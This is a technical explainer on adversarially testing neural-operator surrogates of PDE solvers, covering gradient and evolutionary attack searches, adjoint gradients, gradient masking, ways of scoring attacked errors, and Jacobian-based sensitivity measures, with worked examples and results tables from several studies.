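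5. Repeat from step 2, then restart the whole search from other random changes and keep the largest error found.

Suppose that the input and output are two numbers each, and that changing the input by (δ₁, δ₂) gives the surrogate errors of 1 + δ₁ and 3δ₂ in its two outputs. The squared error and its gradient are

L = (1 + δ₁)² + 9δ₂²

gradient = ( 2(1 + δ₁), 18δ₂ )

The budget is a length of 1, and each step has a length of 0.6.

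| Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | Size of the error, √L |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.6, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 0.5) | (0.12, 0.99) | (0.12, 0.99) | 3.18 |

If the search starts at (0, 0), the gradient is (2, 0), so the first step leads to (0.6, 0). The second step leads to (1.2, 0), which is outside the budget, so the projection moves it back to (1, 0). Every later gradient points the same way, so the search stays there. If the search starts at (0, 0.5) instead, the gradient is (2, 9). The first step leads to (0.13, 1.09), and the projection moves it to (0.12, 0.99), which is almost exactly the worst input.

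A tester who ran only the first search would report a worst error of 2 instead of 3.18. Here, a tiny random change to the starting point would have kept the search from getting stuck at (1, 0), because that point isn't a peak. Real problems can have several peaks of different heights, and a search that stops at a low one has to be restarted from further away to find a higher one.

In several attacks, Sun used the Adam method, which replaces the plain gradient with a running average of recent gradients, rescaled for each input value. The error then rose more smoothly, especially when the solver's gradients were noisy.

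### Getting the solver's gradient

The gradient of ½L3² is (A − B)ᵀe, where e is the difference between surrogate and solver at the current altered input. Standard neural network software computes Aᵀe, but Bᵀe requires derivatives of the solver. On a 256 × 256 grid, B has more than four billion entries, but a calculation called an adjoint finds Bᵀe without constructing B.

If one time step of the solver turns the state zₙ into zₙ₊₁ = Φ(zₙ), the adjoint sets s equal to e at the final time and works backwards:

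sₙ = (Jacobian of Φ at zₙ)ᵀ sₙ₊₁

At the first time step, s is Bᵀe, which covers every input value at once. In Sun's timings, the backward calculation took roughly twice as long as the forward one on all three benchmark problems. For one Navier–Stokes input, the backward calculation took 3.8 seconds and the forward one took 1.9.

The adjoint needs a lot of memory because it uses the states zₙ in reverse order. For Navier–Stokes, the 4,001 vorticity fields take about 1 gigabyte, and the intermediate results within each time step account for most of the 21 gigabytes mentioned earlier. In three dimensions, with 256 points in each direction, the fields alone would take about 250 gigabytes.

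Checkpointing reduces this by storing only K of the N states and recomputing the others one segment at a time. The number of states in memory is then about K + N/K, which is smallest when K = √N. For 4,000 time steps, that means storing 63 states and holding about 126 in memory at once. Other overheads also matter in practice, and Sun's fastest setting used segments of 20 steps. On Burgers, recomputing the states left the gradient exactly the same.

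Some solvers already have an adjoint. Sun explains that a tester can use it by holding the surrogate's prediction u fixed and computing the gradient of ½‖G(x) − u‖². This gives −Bᵀe, and adding Aᵀe completes the gradient. The adjoint must provide derivatives with respect to the input under attack. One written to optimise a design parameter may not provide them for an initial flow field.

Without an adjoint, a tester can estimate the gradient from outputs alone. One method, SPSA, shifts all the input values at once in a random direction, then in the opposite one, and compares the two errors. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), a study of classifiers, uses 16 or 32 samples for each estimate. With 16 pairs of solver runs, a step on Sun's Navier–Stokes problem would take about a minute, compared with nearly three days if the tester changed one value at a time. But 16 random directions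 capture only about 1/64 of the length of a gradient with 65,536 components, so the search would increase the error slowly. Sun mentions such estimates but didn't test them.

### Gradual steps and jumps to the boundary

The worst input often lies at the boundary of the perturbation budget, so a search can save time by jumping straight there. At each step, the search replaces the previous change with one of maximum length along the current gradient. In the worked example, one jump from (0, 0.5) reaches (0.22, 0.98), where the error is 3.17.

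Sun compared jumps with gradual steps. On Burgers, jumps found large errors within a few steps, while gradual steps took longer to reach similar errors and slightly exceeded them in a few settings. Jumps also worked well on Darcy flow, where each jump switches a new set of points instead of adding to the old one. On Navier–Stokes, gradual steps found much larger errors than jumps did.

To find out why, Sun moved along the boundary from one search's final input to the other's, measuring L3 on the way.

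| | Burgers | Navier–Stokes, three inputs | Navier–Stokes, two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3 after jumps | 7.07 | 85 | 115 |
| L3 after gradual steps | 6.34 | 255 | 337 |
| Points in between with at least 95% of the gradual search's L3 | 17 of 17 | 1 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

The damaging inputs form a broad region on Burgers, which either search can easily find, but a narrow one on Navier–Stokes, which a jump can overshoot. In the test on three inputs, L3 fell by an average of 51 after the jumping search first reached the boundary, but rose by 43 after the gradual search did. Five inputs are a small sample, but the difference is large. A tester using only jumps would have reported about a third of the error that gradual steps found.

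### Searching with outputs alone

Differential evolution needs no gradients. Roy and colleagues used it in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* to attack their four heat-exchanger surrogates. When the attack may change three of the 102 inputs, each candidate is a list of three positions and three new values, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The search begins with 120 candidates and runs for up to 150 generations. In each generation, it does the following for every candidate:

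1. Take the best candidate so far and add a multiple of the difference between two others. The multiple is a random number between 0.5 and 1.
2. Round the positions to whole numbers and clip the values to the range from −1 to 1.
3. Run the surrogate on the resulting input.
4. Replace the old candidate if the new one moves the prediction further.

For example, if only one input may change, the best candidate might set input 60 to 0.8, while two others set input 40 to 0.5 and input 20 to −0.1. The search adds half the difference between those two to the best candidate. The new position is 60 + 0.5 × (40 − 20) = 70, and the new value is 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.5 − (−0.1)) = 1.1, which the search clips to 1. The moves are large at first, when the candidates differ widely, and shrink as the candidates become more alike.

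A search over three inputs can take 120 × 150 = 18,000 runs of the surrogate, and the average attack took about two minutes. This was practical only because the search didn't run the solver. At 45 to 90 minutes per solver run, maximising L3 in the same way would take one and a half to three years per attack. The method suits attacks that change only a few inputs, because the team used 20 candidates per generation for every number the search had to choose. A Burgers profile with 1,024 values would need 20,480 candidates per generation.

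### Comparing searches on the heat exchanger

The team also attacked the surrogates with projected gradient ascent, using 100 steps and random restarts. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each search moved the prediction by more than 30%. As in the rest of that study, the change is measured from the surrogate's own clean prediction, so these percentages show how well each search moves predictions, not how well it finds errors.

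| Surrogate | Gradient search, 3 inputs | Differential evolution, 3 inputs | Gradient search, 10 inputs | Differential evolution, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 10 | 16 | 36 | 36 |
| NOMAD | 30 | 22 | 82 | 66 |
| S-DeepONet | 6 | 94 | 44 | 100 |
| POD-DeepONet | 0 | 34 | 6 | 34 |

Some figures for differential evolution differ from those for all 310 test cases, so the comparison probably used a smaller sample. Every percentage is a multiple of two, which would fit 50 cases.

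The choice of search changes which surrogate looks most fragile. With three inputs changed, gradient search succeeded most often on NOMAD and rarely on S-DeepONet, while differential evolution succeeded on almost every S-DeepONet case. Neither search was always better. With ten inputs changed, gradient search succeeded on 82% of NOMAD cases, compared with 66% for differential evolution.

The NOMAD result also shows that a search can give consistent results when repeated and still miss many successful attacks. The team ran differential evolution with five random seeds, and its success rate on NOMAD with ten inputs had a standard deviation of only 2.8 percentage points.

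The two searches didn't receive equal effort. Gradient search took about 4 to 5 seconds per attack on three of the surrogates and 52 seconds on S-DeepONet, where a software incompatibility slowed it down. Its step size was 0.01. If each step moved a value by that amount, 100 steps could move it by at most 1, which is half of the allowed range from −1 to 1. More or larger steps might have narrowed the gap.

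With three inputs changed, random changes succeeded on 1.0% of 310 S-DeepONet cases, and differential evolution succeeded on 94.5%. But the random baseline had 50 trials per case, while differential evolution could try up to 18,000 candidates.

This difference could matter a great deal. The random success rates all correspond to whole numbers of cases, so a case probably counted as a success if any of its 50 trials passed the threshold. If every case were equally easy, a 1.0% chance of success in 50 trials would become about 97% in 18,000 trials. If a few cases were easy and the rest nearly impossible, the rate would rise much less. Giving both methods the same number of surrogate runs would separate the quality of the search from the number of attempts.

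### Uninformative gradients

Sometimes the gradient fails to lead towards larger errors even though they exist within the budget. Researchers who study classifiers call this gradient masking. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) describes three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, for example because the calculation includes rounding or is numerically unstable.
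- Stochastic gradients depend on randomness during the test.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large to be useful.

In tests of surrogates, the solver's gradient can also mislead the search. If a small disturbance in a chaotic flow doubles every time unit, it grows about a millionfold in 20 units. The derivative is then correct but very large, and it accurately predicts the effect of only very small changes. This might help explain why a search that left out some of the solver's derivatives slightly outperformed the full gradient at Sun's largest Navier–Stokes budget.

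*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists several warning signs for classifiers. The heat-exchanger results contain at least three of them:

| Warning sign | Heat-exchanger result |
|---|---|
| A search without gradients does better than one with them | S-DeepONet, three inputs: 94% against 6% |
| Random changes do better than gradient search | POD-DeepONet, three inputs: random changes moved the prediction by 11.5% on average, gradient search by 1.8% |
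| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | POD-DeepONet, gradient search: 6% with one input, 0% with three |

These signs show that the gradient search was weak, but not why. On S-DeepONet, the search had to choose one of 171,700 possible sets of three inputs. The gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it can be a poor guide to which values to replace completely.

For POD-DeepONet, Roy and colleagues blame nearly flat gradients. However, they found that almost all of the model's sensitivity lies in a single input, and a gradient with one dominant component should lead the search to that input. Because the derivatives were small, the search may have barely moved if its steps were proportional to the gradient. Steps of a fixed length would fix this. The researchers also warn that gradients can vanish if dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training,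 is active during an attack, but a tester can turn it off.

### Checking whether the search has finished

The simplest check is to add steps and restarts until the error stops rising. *MemLoss* (2025) does this for an image classifier and finds that its accuracy falls only slightly. A stable error is necessary, but it doesn't prove that the search found the worst input. The first search in the worked example would pass the check for added steps, because its error stays at 2 however long it runs.

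Restarting a search from different points can change the measured error without changing how models compare. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using three random starts per input made attacks on image models more successful but didn't change which design was more vulnerable. Switching to a different kind of search can change the comparison, as the heat-exchanger surrogates show.

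Running several similar attacks adds little evidence, because they can all fail for the same reason. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked image classifiers with changes of unlimited size, which should have reduced their accuracy to zero. On one network, every attack that took repeated gradient steps failed to do so, and one of them left accuracy at 16%. On one version of that network, a single-step attack did reduce accuracy to zero.

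A surrogate has no label to flip, but a tester can similarly check that the error exceeds the tolerance at a very large budget. Sun's attacks all follow gradients, so a gradient-free search would be a useful independent check. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* compared the two kinds of attack on a range of classifiers. PGD was stronger than SPSA on most of them, as expected, but the Laplace RFC showed gradient masking.

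A check that needs less computation is to attack one surrogate and try the resulting altered inputs on another. If they cause larger errors than a direct attack on the second surrogate, the direct attack was too weak, as *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) explains for classifiers. This takes one solver run per altered input, and the tester can reuse the result for every surrogate of the same solver. The heat-exchanger transfer results are too inconsistent for this check.

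*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that a classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so an attack has to maximise a smoother substitute, and that such attacks are known to overestimate robustness. Surrogates largely avoid this problem because their error is already continuous and a search can maximise the same L3 that the tester reports.

If the measured error falls as the budget grows, this can show that a search missed a worse input, even when each search seems to have finished. On POD-DeepONet, differential evolution moved the prediction by more than 20% in 73.6% of cases with three inputs changed, but in only 71.9% with five or ten. A tester can prevent such drops by starting each search from the worst input found at the next smaller budget.

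## Turning attacked errors into scores and rankings

After attacking n test inputs, a tester has a clean error cᵢ and an attacked error aᵢ for each input, where aᵢ is the largest error the search found. To compare surrogates, the tester has to reduce these errors to one or two figures, and the choice of formula can determine which surrogate looks best.

### Ways to combine the errors

These are the usual choices:

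mean attacked error = (a₁ + … + aₙ) / n

95% quantile = the smallest value that at least 95% of the aᵢ do not exceed

maximum = the largest aᵢ

increase = mean attacked error − mean clean error

ratio = mean attacked error / mean clean error

success rate at threshold t = (number of inputs with aᵢ > t) / n

sum = mean clean error + mean attacked error

The mean attacked error can hide rare failures. Suppose one surrogate has an error of 10% on all 100 inputs, while another has 5% on 95 inputs and 105% on the other five. Both means are 10%, but the 99% quantiles are 10% and 105%.

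The maximum error depends on a single input and tends to rise as the tester adds more inputs. Estimating high quantiles requires many inputs. A test of 20 random inputs has only an 18% chance of including one from the worst 1%, and raising that chance to 95% takes 299 inputs.

The increase and the ratio can both reward a surrogate for being inaccurate to begin with:

| Surrogate | Clean error | Attacked error | Increase | Ratio | Sum |
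|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 8% | 7 points | 8 | 9% |
| B | 4% | 10% | 6 points | 2.5 | 14% |

Surrogate A is more accurate both before and after the attack, yet B has the smaller increase in error and the smaller ratio of attacked to clean error. These two statistics measure how much accuracy each surrogate loses under attack, so they don't by themselves determine which one to use. The ratio also depends on the error measure. If the reference fields stay about the same size, a ratio of 8 in relative L2 error corresponds to about 64 in mean squared error.

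The sum ranks A first here, but it gives the same score to a surrogate with 1% clean error and 9% attacked error as to one with 5% for both. The sum is twice the average error a user would see if half of all inputs produced errors as large as the attacked ones. If only one input in 100 does, the first surrogate's average error is 1.08% and the second's is 5%. A tester who can estimate the share p of such inputs could use (1 − p) × clean error + p × attacked error instead.

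### Success rates and confidence intervals

A success rate can change sharply when the threshold moves. Sun lists the increase in mean squared error for each of the 20 Navier–Stokes inputs. At a budget of 32, the success rate depends on the threshold as follows:

| An attack succeeds if the increase exceeds | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| 1.0 | 13 of 20 | 65% |
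| 1.1 | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| 1.2 | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 2 of 20 | 10% |

Six inputs have increases between 1.0 and 1.1, so raising the threshold slightly nearly halves the success rate. Changing the threshold can also reverse a ranking. Two of the heat-exchanger surrogates, NOMAD and POD-DeepONet, switched order when attacks changed three inputs and the threshold rose from 20% to 30%. A tester can avoid choosing a convenient threshold by basing it on the user's tolerance before the test, or by plotting the success rate at every threshold.

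With only 20 inputs, the rates are also imprecise. For k successes in n trials, let p = k/n. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion, is

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The 95% Wilson interval for the attack success rate is 43% to 82% for 13 successes out of 20, and 18% to 57% for 7 out of 20. If no attack succeeds on n inputs, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, so zero successes on 20 inputs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%.

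For a mean, the usual 95% interval is the mean plus or minus t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation and t is about 2.1 for 20 inputs. Sun's 20 increases have a mean of 1.13 and a standard deviation of 0.40, so the interval is 0.95 to 1.32. For a ratio or a quantile, a tester can bootstrap by drawing n inputs from the test set with replacement, recomputing the statistic, repeating this thousands of times and taking the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The bootstrap doesn't work for the maximum, because no resample can contain an error larger than the largest one observed.

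A tester comparing two surrogates should attack both on the same inputs and compute an interval from the difference in error on each input. Suppose one surrogate has attacked errors of 5%, 10% and 20% on three inputs, and the other has 6%, 11% and 21%. The errors vary widely across inputs, but the second surrogate's error is always one percentage point higher.

All these intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test inputs. Retraining the same network from different random starting weights could also change its attacked error, and Sun notes that the spreads in that study don't include this variation. To compare training methods instead of individual networks, a tester would have to train several networks with each method. A weak search also makes every attacked error too low, and a confidence interval can't correct for that.

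### Five ways to train a Burgers surrogate

In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Roy and colleagues used the sum to compare five training strategies on Burgers' equation. The attack was the smooth bump described earlier, which covers about 20 of the profile's 64 grid points, and the attacked error was L3. They used differential evolution to choose the bump's position and its height, which could range from −0.3 to 0.3.

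Each strategy used 600 training simulations. The standard strategy trained an ordinary DeepONet on smooth profiles, and the mixed strategy added random bumps to 60% of them. The denoising strategy also used smooth profiles but placed a small network in front of the DeepONet. This network compressed the 64 input values to 32 numbers, expanded them again and blended the result with the original input, which should remove some fine detail.

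Active learning started with 50 training simulations. In each round, it attacked the current network to find its weak spots and added 20 simulations, some with bumps at those spots. A minimum share of each new batch, between 30% and 70%, had to be smooth profiles, and this minimum rose whenever the clean error grew by more than 10%. The fifth strategy combined active learning with denoising.

| Strategy | Clean error | Attacked error | Sum | Ratio |
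|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.27% | 12.15% | 15.42% | 3.7 |
| Mixed | 3.97% | 4.53% | 8.49% | 1.1 |
| Denoising | 2.59% | 2.64% | 5.22% | 1.02 |
| Active learning | 1.69% | 1.74% | 3.42% | 1.03 |
| Active learning and denoising | 1.21% | 0.83% | 2.04% | 0.7 |

The ratio hardly separates denoising from active learning, although active learning has an attacked error about a third lower.

The strategies didn't use equal amounts of computation. Roy and colleagues first trained each network for 200 passes through its data, and active learning then added about 27 rounds of 100 passes each. If each round continued from the previous weights, the active-learning networks had much more training, which could explain part of their lower clean error. The active-learning algorithm also needs extra solver runs to measure the attacked error in every round, but its stopping rule counts only the training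 examples.

The attacks in the final test add the same kind of bump that three of the training strategies used. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks might give different results and that they trained each network only once.

### An attacked error below the clean error

The best strategy's attacked error, 0.83%, is lower than its clean error, 1.21%. This shouldn't be possible if both figures describe the same inputs and the attack finds the largest error. A bump of height zero is within the budget and leaves the input unchanged, so

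largest error within the budget ≥ error with no change = clean error

This holds for every input, and therefore for the mean. Roy and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. They also don't state how many test profiles they used or which quantity the search maximised. There are several possible causes:

- **Different inputs.** They may have attacked only some of the test profiles, and the network may be more accurate on those.
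- **A different search target.** The search may have maximised how far the prediction moved, as in the group's heat-exchanger study. The final error can then fall below the clean error. In one of Sun's Darcy tests, an attack that ignored the solver's gradient lowered the mean squared error by 32%. The drop from 1.21% to 0.83% is larger, about 53% when squared.
- **A different measure.** The search may have maximised the absolute error, while the paper reports the relative error. Suppose the absolute error rises from 0.0121 to 0.0125, but the bump increases the size of the solver's field from 1 to 1.5. The relative error then falls from 1.21% to 0.83%.
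- **An incomplete search.** The search may have missed the worst bump. This seems less likely, because it had only two numbers to choose and ran for 40 iterations.

If the inputs and the measure were the same, the best strategy's true worst error is at least 1.21%, and its sum is at least 2.42%. A sum of 2.42% would still be the lowest in the table, but the improvement over the standard network would be 84% instead of 87%. If the search had the wrong target, though, the other attacked errors may also be too low, which makes the order of the better strategies uncertain. The standard network is still clearly weak, because its error of 12.15% against the solver is real whichever search found it.

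A tester can prevent the problem by including the unchanged input among the candidates and keeping the one with the largest error. Any input with aᵢ below cᵢ then indicates a mistake in the code or the data.

### Familiar and shifted inputs

A ranking can also depend on which inputs the tester attacks. Sun continued training a Burgers surrogate in several ways, then attacked each version with seven searches. Four of the training methods used inputs from attacks that maximised L1, L2, the stop-gradient form of L3 and the full-gradient form of L3, respectively. A fifth added random changes to the inputs and reran the solver to get the correct outputs. Sun tested 50 inputs from the original distribution and 50 from a shifted one.

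The table gives mean squared errors in millionths. The worst attack was always the one that maximised L3 with the full gradient.

| Further training | Familiar: clean | Familiar: worst attack | Familiar: ratio | Shifted: clean | Shifted: worst attack | Shifted: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 273 | 2.7 | 894 | 1,458 | 1.6 |
| L1 attacks | 1.1 | 20.6 | 19 | 506 | 873 | 1.7 |
| L2 attacks | 3.4 | 30.4 | 9.0 | 554 | 935 | 1.7 |
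| L3 attacks, stop-gradient | 2.6 | 28.7 | 11 | 463 | 788 | 1.7 |
| L3 attacks, full gradient | 6.5 | 13.8 | 2.1 | 138 | 272 | 2.0 |
| Random changes, solver rerun | 0.6 | 6.8 | 11 | 398 | 770 | 1.9 |

On familiar inputs, training on random changes gave the lowest attacked error, about half that of full-gradient L3 training. On shifted inputs, L3 training gave the lowest attacked error by a wide margin. The ratio would have been a poor guide in both cases. On shifted inputs, for example, the surrogate with no further training had the lowest ratio but the highest attacked error.

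Which method is better depends on how often inputs are shifted. If a share s of inputs is shifted, the average worst error is 13.8(1 − s) + 272s after L3 training and 6.8(1 − s) + 770s after training on random changes. The two are equal at s ≈ 1.4%, and L3 training has the lower error above that share.

Random changes take much less computation to generate. In a separate comparison with about 7.4 hours of training each, the random method completed 7,859 passes through the data and L3 training completed 1,000. On familiar inputs, the random method's clean error was 0.16%, compared with 0.46% for L3 training. Averaged over 50 shifted data sets, which included rougher curves, mixtures of sine waves and a square wave, the random method's error was 3.7%, compared with 2.3% for L3 training. Sun's explanation is that the random changes always come from the same distribution, whereas the attacks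 target the network's current weaknesses.

### The cost to clean accuracy

On Burgers' equation, all five methods also reduced the clean error. On Darcy flow, the method whose worst error was lowest made clean predictions less accurate. Sun attacked eight versions of a Darcy surrogate on 20 familiar inputs, with 437 switched points and eight kinds of attack. One version was trained on attacks that maximised the residual in the governing equation, and another was trained on random changes but with the original solutions as targets. The mean squared errors below are in units of 10⁻⁷.

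| Further training | Clean | Under L1 attack | Worst of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.84 | 7.38 |
| L1 attacks | 0.26 | 0.25 | 3.34 |
| L2 attacks | 0.27 | 0.33 | 3.07 |
| L3 attacks, stop-gradient | 0.26 | 0.29 | 3.17 |
| L3 attacks, full gradient | 0.64 | 1.21 | 2.74 |
| Residual attacks | 0.24 | 0.28 | 3.14 |
| Random changes, original targets | 0.31 | 0.33 | 4.00 |
| Random changes, solver rerun | 0.23 | 0.26 | 3.19 |

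Full-gradient L3 training gave the lowest worst error but the highest clean error. The surrogate trained this way had the highest error of the eight versions under six of the eight attacks, so a tester who used only one of those six would have ranked it last.

L3 training has a slightly lower attacked error than training on random changes with the solver rerun (2.74 against 3.19), but its clean error is almost three times as high. By the weighted average described earlier, L3 training is the better choice only if about 48% or more of the inputs are as bad as the attacked ones. Few users would choose it for familiar inputs.

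The extra training also raised the relative L2 error on clean test inputs, which started at 2.3%. After about 24 minutes, the error was 4.0% with full-gradient L3 and between 2.5% and 2.9% with the other methods. It rose further with more L3 training, reaching 4.8% after 3,000 passes.

In return, L3 training again helped on shifted inputs. At equal training time, its error averaged 5.5% over 50 shifted data sets, compared with 7.8% for the stop-gradient version. Sun trained only on attacked inputs. Sun suggests that a network of limited size may have to give up some accuracy on familiar inputs to gain it elsewhere, but didn't test this by varying the network's size or the mix of attacked and unaltered inputs.

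In the study by Roy and colleagues, only the mixed strategy, which trained on random bumps, had such a cost.

### Clean error as a predictor of the ranking

The table shows the number of surrogate pairs in these results where the surrogate with the lower clean error also has the lower attacked error, leaving out one tied pair. If clean error were unrelated to attacked error, this would be true of about half of the pairs.

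| Clean error on | Attacked error on | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Burgers, Roy and colleagues | The same problem | 9 of 10 |
| Burgers, Sun, familiar inputs | Familiar inputs | 12 of 15 |
| Burgers, Sun, shifted inputs | Shifted inputs | 15 of 15 |
| Burgers, Sun, familiar inputs | Shifted inputs | 10 of 15 |
| Darcy, Sun, familiar inputs | Familiar inputs | 14 of 27 |

Clean error predicts the ranking under attack well on Burgers and no better than chance on Darcy flow. Some agreement is automatic, because a complete attack can't produce an error below the clean one. Agreement is perfect on shifted inputs because the attack multiplied every surrogate's error by a similar factor, between 1.6 and 2.0, which left the order unchanged. On familiar inputs, the factors ranged from 2.1 to 19.

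The fourth row is closest to ordinary practice, where a tester has only familiar inputs but the surrogate later receives unfamiliar ones. In that row, full-gradient L3 training ranked fifth of six by clean error, although it had the lowest attacked error on shifted inputs. Clean error is also of little use when candidates are about equally accurate, as the four heat-exchanger surrogates were.

The counts come from only a few networks, most of which share a design or a starting point, so they can't establish a general rule. A related study, *Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested models in climate modelling, quantum chemistry, fluid dynamics, wireless communications and quantum chromodynamics (the theory of the force that binds quarks together). In all five fields, small structured changes to the input could destabilise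 the predictions of models that were highly accurate under normal conditions. The more accurate of two models could still be the more robust one. The study also found that the pattern of failure differed between fields, which is a reason to repeat the attack on each new problem instead of reusing a ranking from another.

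## Sensitivity measures that avoid a full search

An attack on one input can take 50 or 100 steps, most of which need a solver run and its gradient. Some diagnostics need far less computation because they use only derivatives at the original input, which show how fast an output changes under small changes to that input. These diagnostics differ in whether they measure the sensitivity of the surrogate's prediction or of its error.

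### The largest singular value

Suppose a surrogate has two inputs and two outputs, with the Jacobian

J = [2, 2; −1, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. A small input change δ moves the output by about Jδ. The table shows this for four changes of size 1.

| Input change | Output change | Size of output change |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, −1) | 2.24 |
| (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 2.24 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | (2.83, 0) | 2.83 |
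| (0.71, −0.71) | (0, −1.41) | 1.41 |

The largest singular value, σ₁, is the greatest output change that any input change of size 1 can produce. Here it is 2.83, the square root of 8, the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ = [5, 3; 3, 5]. Changing both inputs together has more effect than changing either one alone, so a test that varies one input at a time would underestimate the sensitivity.

For a large Jacobian J, a tester can use power iteration to estimate the most sensitive input direction. The method starts with a random input change h, replaces it with Jᵀ(Jh) rescaled to size 1, and repeats with the new h, which gradually turns towards that direction.

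### Sensitivity of the surrogate and of its error

As before, let A and B be the Jacobians of the surrogate and the solver, and let H = A − B be the Jacobian of the error operator. The triangle inequality gives

σ₁(H) ≥ |σ₁(A) − σ₁(B)|

An accurate surrogate of a sensitive system must also be sensitive. If the matrix J above is the solver's Jacobian, a perfect surrogate also has a σ₁ of 2.83. The error field of a less sensitive surrogate, with a σ₁ of only 0.5, would change by at least 2.33 per unit of input in some direction.

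The same inequality gives a reason to measure A. If the surrogate is much more sensitive than the solver, the excess must be error. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StablePDENet*, start from numerical analysis, where a method is stable if small changes in the data cause proportionally small changes in the solution. They require the same of a network:

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ C‖δ‖

for every small change δ and some fixed C. Their baseline is a DeepONet trained on the residual instead of solver data. StablePDENet adds training on inputs that an attack has altered to increase the residual. The table gives the largest singular value of each network's own Jacobian on unaltered inputs, followed by its clean and attacked errors.

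| Problem | Baseline: σ₁(A) | Baseline: clean, attacked error | StablePDENet: σ₁(A) | StablePDENet: clean, attacked error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration, du/dx = f | 3.97 | 1.9%, 74% | 1.06 | 1.2%, 5.8% |
| Poisson, one dimension | 27.7 | 1.3%, 1,054% | 0.29 | 0.5%, 1.2% |
| Poisson, two dimensions | 0.009 | 11.3%, 53% | 0.008 | 10.5%, 9.7% |
| Elliptic, −u″ + 2u = f | 5.85 | 1.9%, 72% | 0.81 | 2.2%, 2.9% |
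| Heat, altered starting state | 14.0 | 1.9%, 59% | 1.92 | 3.4%, 3.6% |

For the one-dimensional Poisson equation, −u″ = f with u = 0 at both ends, a tester who knew the correct σ₁ could have found the baseline surrogate's fault from its Jacobian, without running the solver. A source of sin(πx) produces the solution sin(πx)/π², and finer waves produce smaller solutions. If the input and output grids have the same number of points, the correct σ₁ is therefore 1/π², or about 0.10. The baseline's σ₁ is 27.7, more than 270 times as large, so nearly all of its sensitivity is error.

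The cause may be the training data. Every source was a cubic polynomial, which has only four coefficients, but the network received it as 100 values. The training sources therefore varied in only 4 of 100 independent directions, and training gave the network no information about how to respond to changes in the other 96.

In two dimensions, however, the two networks have almost the same σ₁, even though the baseline's error under attack is more than five times StablePDENet's. StablePDENet's attacked errors may also be too low. The search maximised the L2 distance from the original solution, and Huang and colleagues describe only one set of attacked inputs per problem, so the search may not have targeted StablePDENet. Its error on the two-dimensional Poisson problem fell from 10.5% to 9.7% under attack, which is consistent with that explanation.

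Keeping the residual small on altered inputs pushes the surrogate's Jacobian, A, towards the solver's instead of towards zero. For the Poisson equation, the residual is −F(f)″ − f, where F is the surrogate and f is the source. If the source changes by h, the residual changes by about −(Ah)″ − h, which is zero when Ah is the correct solution for the source h. Huang and colleagues first explained the improvement less specifically, as a limit on the surrogate's derivative.

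A later version of the paper made matching the solver's sensitivity the explicit goal. It applied the same perturbation to the solver and the networks, then divided each change in output, and the change in error, by the size of the perturbation. The results below are for a perturbation limit of 0.05. The Helmholtz equation describes waves of a single frequency.

| Problem | Solver | Baseline: prediction | Baseline: error | StablePDENet: prediction | StablePDENet: error |
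|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.113 | 9.64 | 9.63 | 0.302 | 0.319 |
| Poisson | 0.0084 | 9.72 | 9.71 | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| Burgers | 0.328 | 1.64 | 1.38 | 0.422 | 0.207 |
| Helmholtz | 0.0143 | 0.0140 | 0.0035 | 0.0128 | 0.0018 |

On the Helmholtz problem, the baseline's prediction moves by almost exactly the right amount, yet its error changes nearly twice as much as StablePDENet's. The prediction moves partly in the wrong direction, which can't be detected by comparing only the sizes of the changes.

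On heat and Poisson, StablePDENet is far less sensitive than the baseline, but its error still changes more than the correct solution does. A surrogate that ignored this perturbation would have an error response equal to the solver's response, which is 0.113 on heat. StablePDENet's error response there is 0.319. The fall in sensitivity from 9.64 to 0.302 does not show this remaining fault.

Measuring these responses requires no derivatives, only two solver runs and two surrogate runs per perturbation. The result applies only to the perturbation tested, whereas σ₁(H) covers all small ones. A tester can also compare the input patterns that most affect the surrogate's output with those that most affect the solver's. For one Burgers input, Sun plotted the eight strongest patterns for two surrogates and the solver. The Fourier neural operator's patterns closely matched the solver's, but the DeepONet's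 were much less similar.

### The Jacobian-error measure

Sun proposes a measure that takes the existing error into account. Let e = F(x) − G(x) be the error field at the original input. The measure gives the fastest rate at which half the squared error, ½‖e‖², can grow:

1. By the linear approximation used earlier, a small input change h increases half the squared error by about ⟨e, Hh⟩ + ½‖Hh‖².
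2. For a small enough change, the second term is negligible. The first equals ⟨Hᵀe, h⟩.
3. Among changes of size 1, this inner product is largest when h points along Hᵀe. Its value is then ‖Hᵀe‖.

Sun calls ‖Hᵀe‖ the Jacobian-error measure. It is the length of the gradient that an attack maximising L3 follows when it starts at the original input. For a small budget ε, the largest increase in half the squared error is about ε‖Hᵀe‖.

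The largest singular value of H gives the greatest distance the error field can move for a unit change in the input, even if the movement adds little to the existing error. For example, let H = [1, 0; 0, 0.1] and e = (0, 1). A unit change in the first input moves the error field by 1, but at right angles to the existing error. A unit change in the second moves it by only 0.1, but in the direction of the existing error. The table gives the increase in half the squared error.

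| Size of change | First input changed | Second input changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
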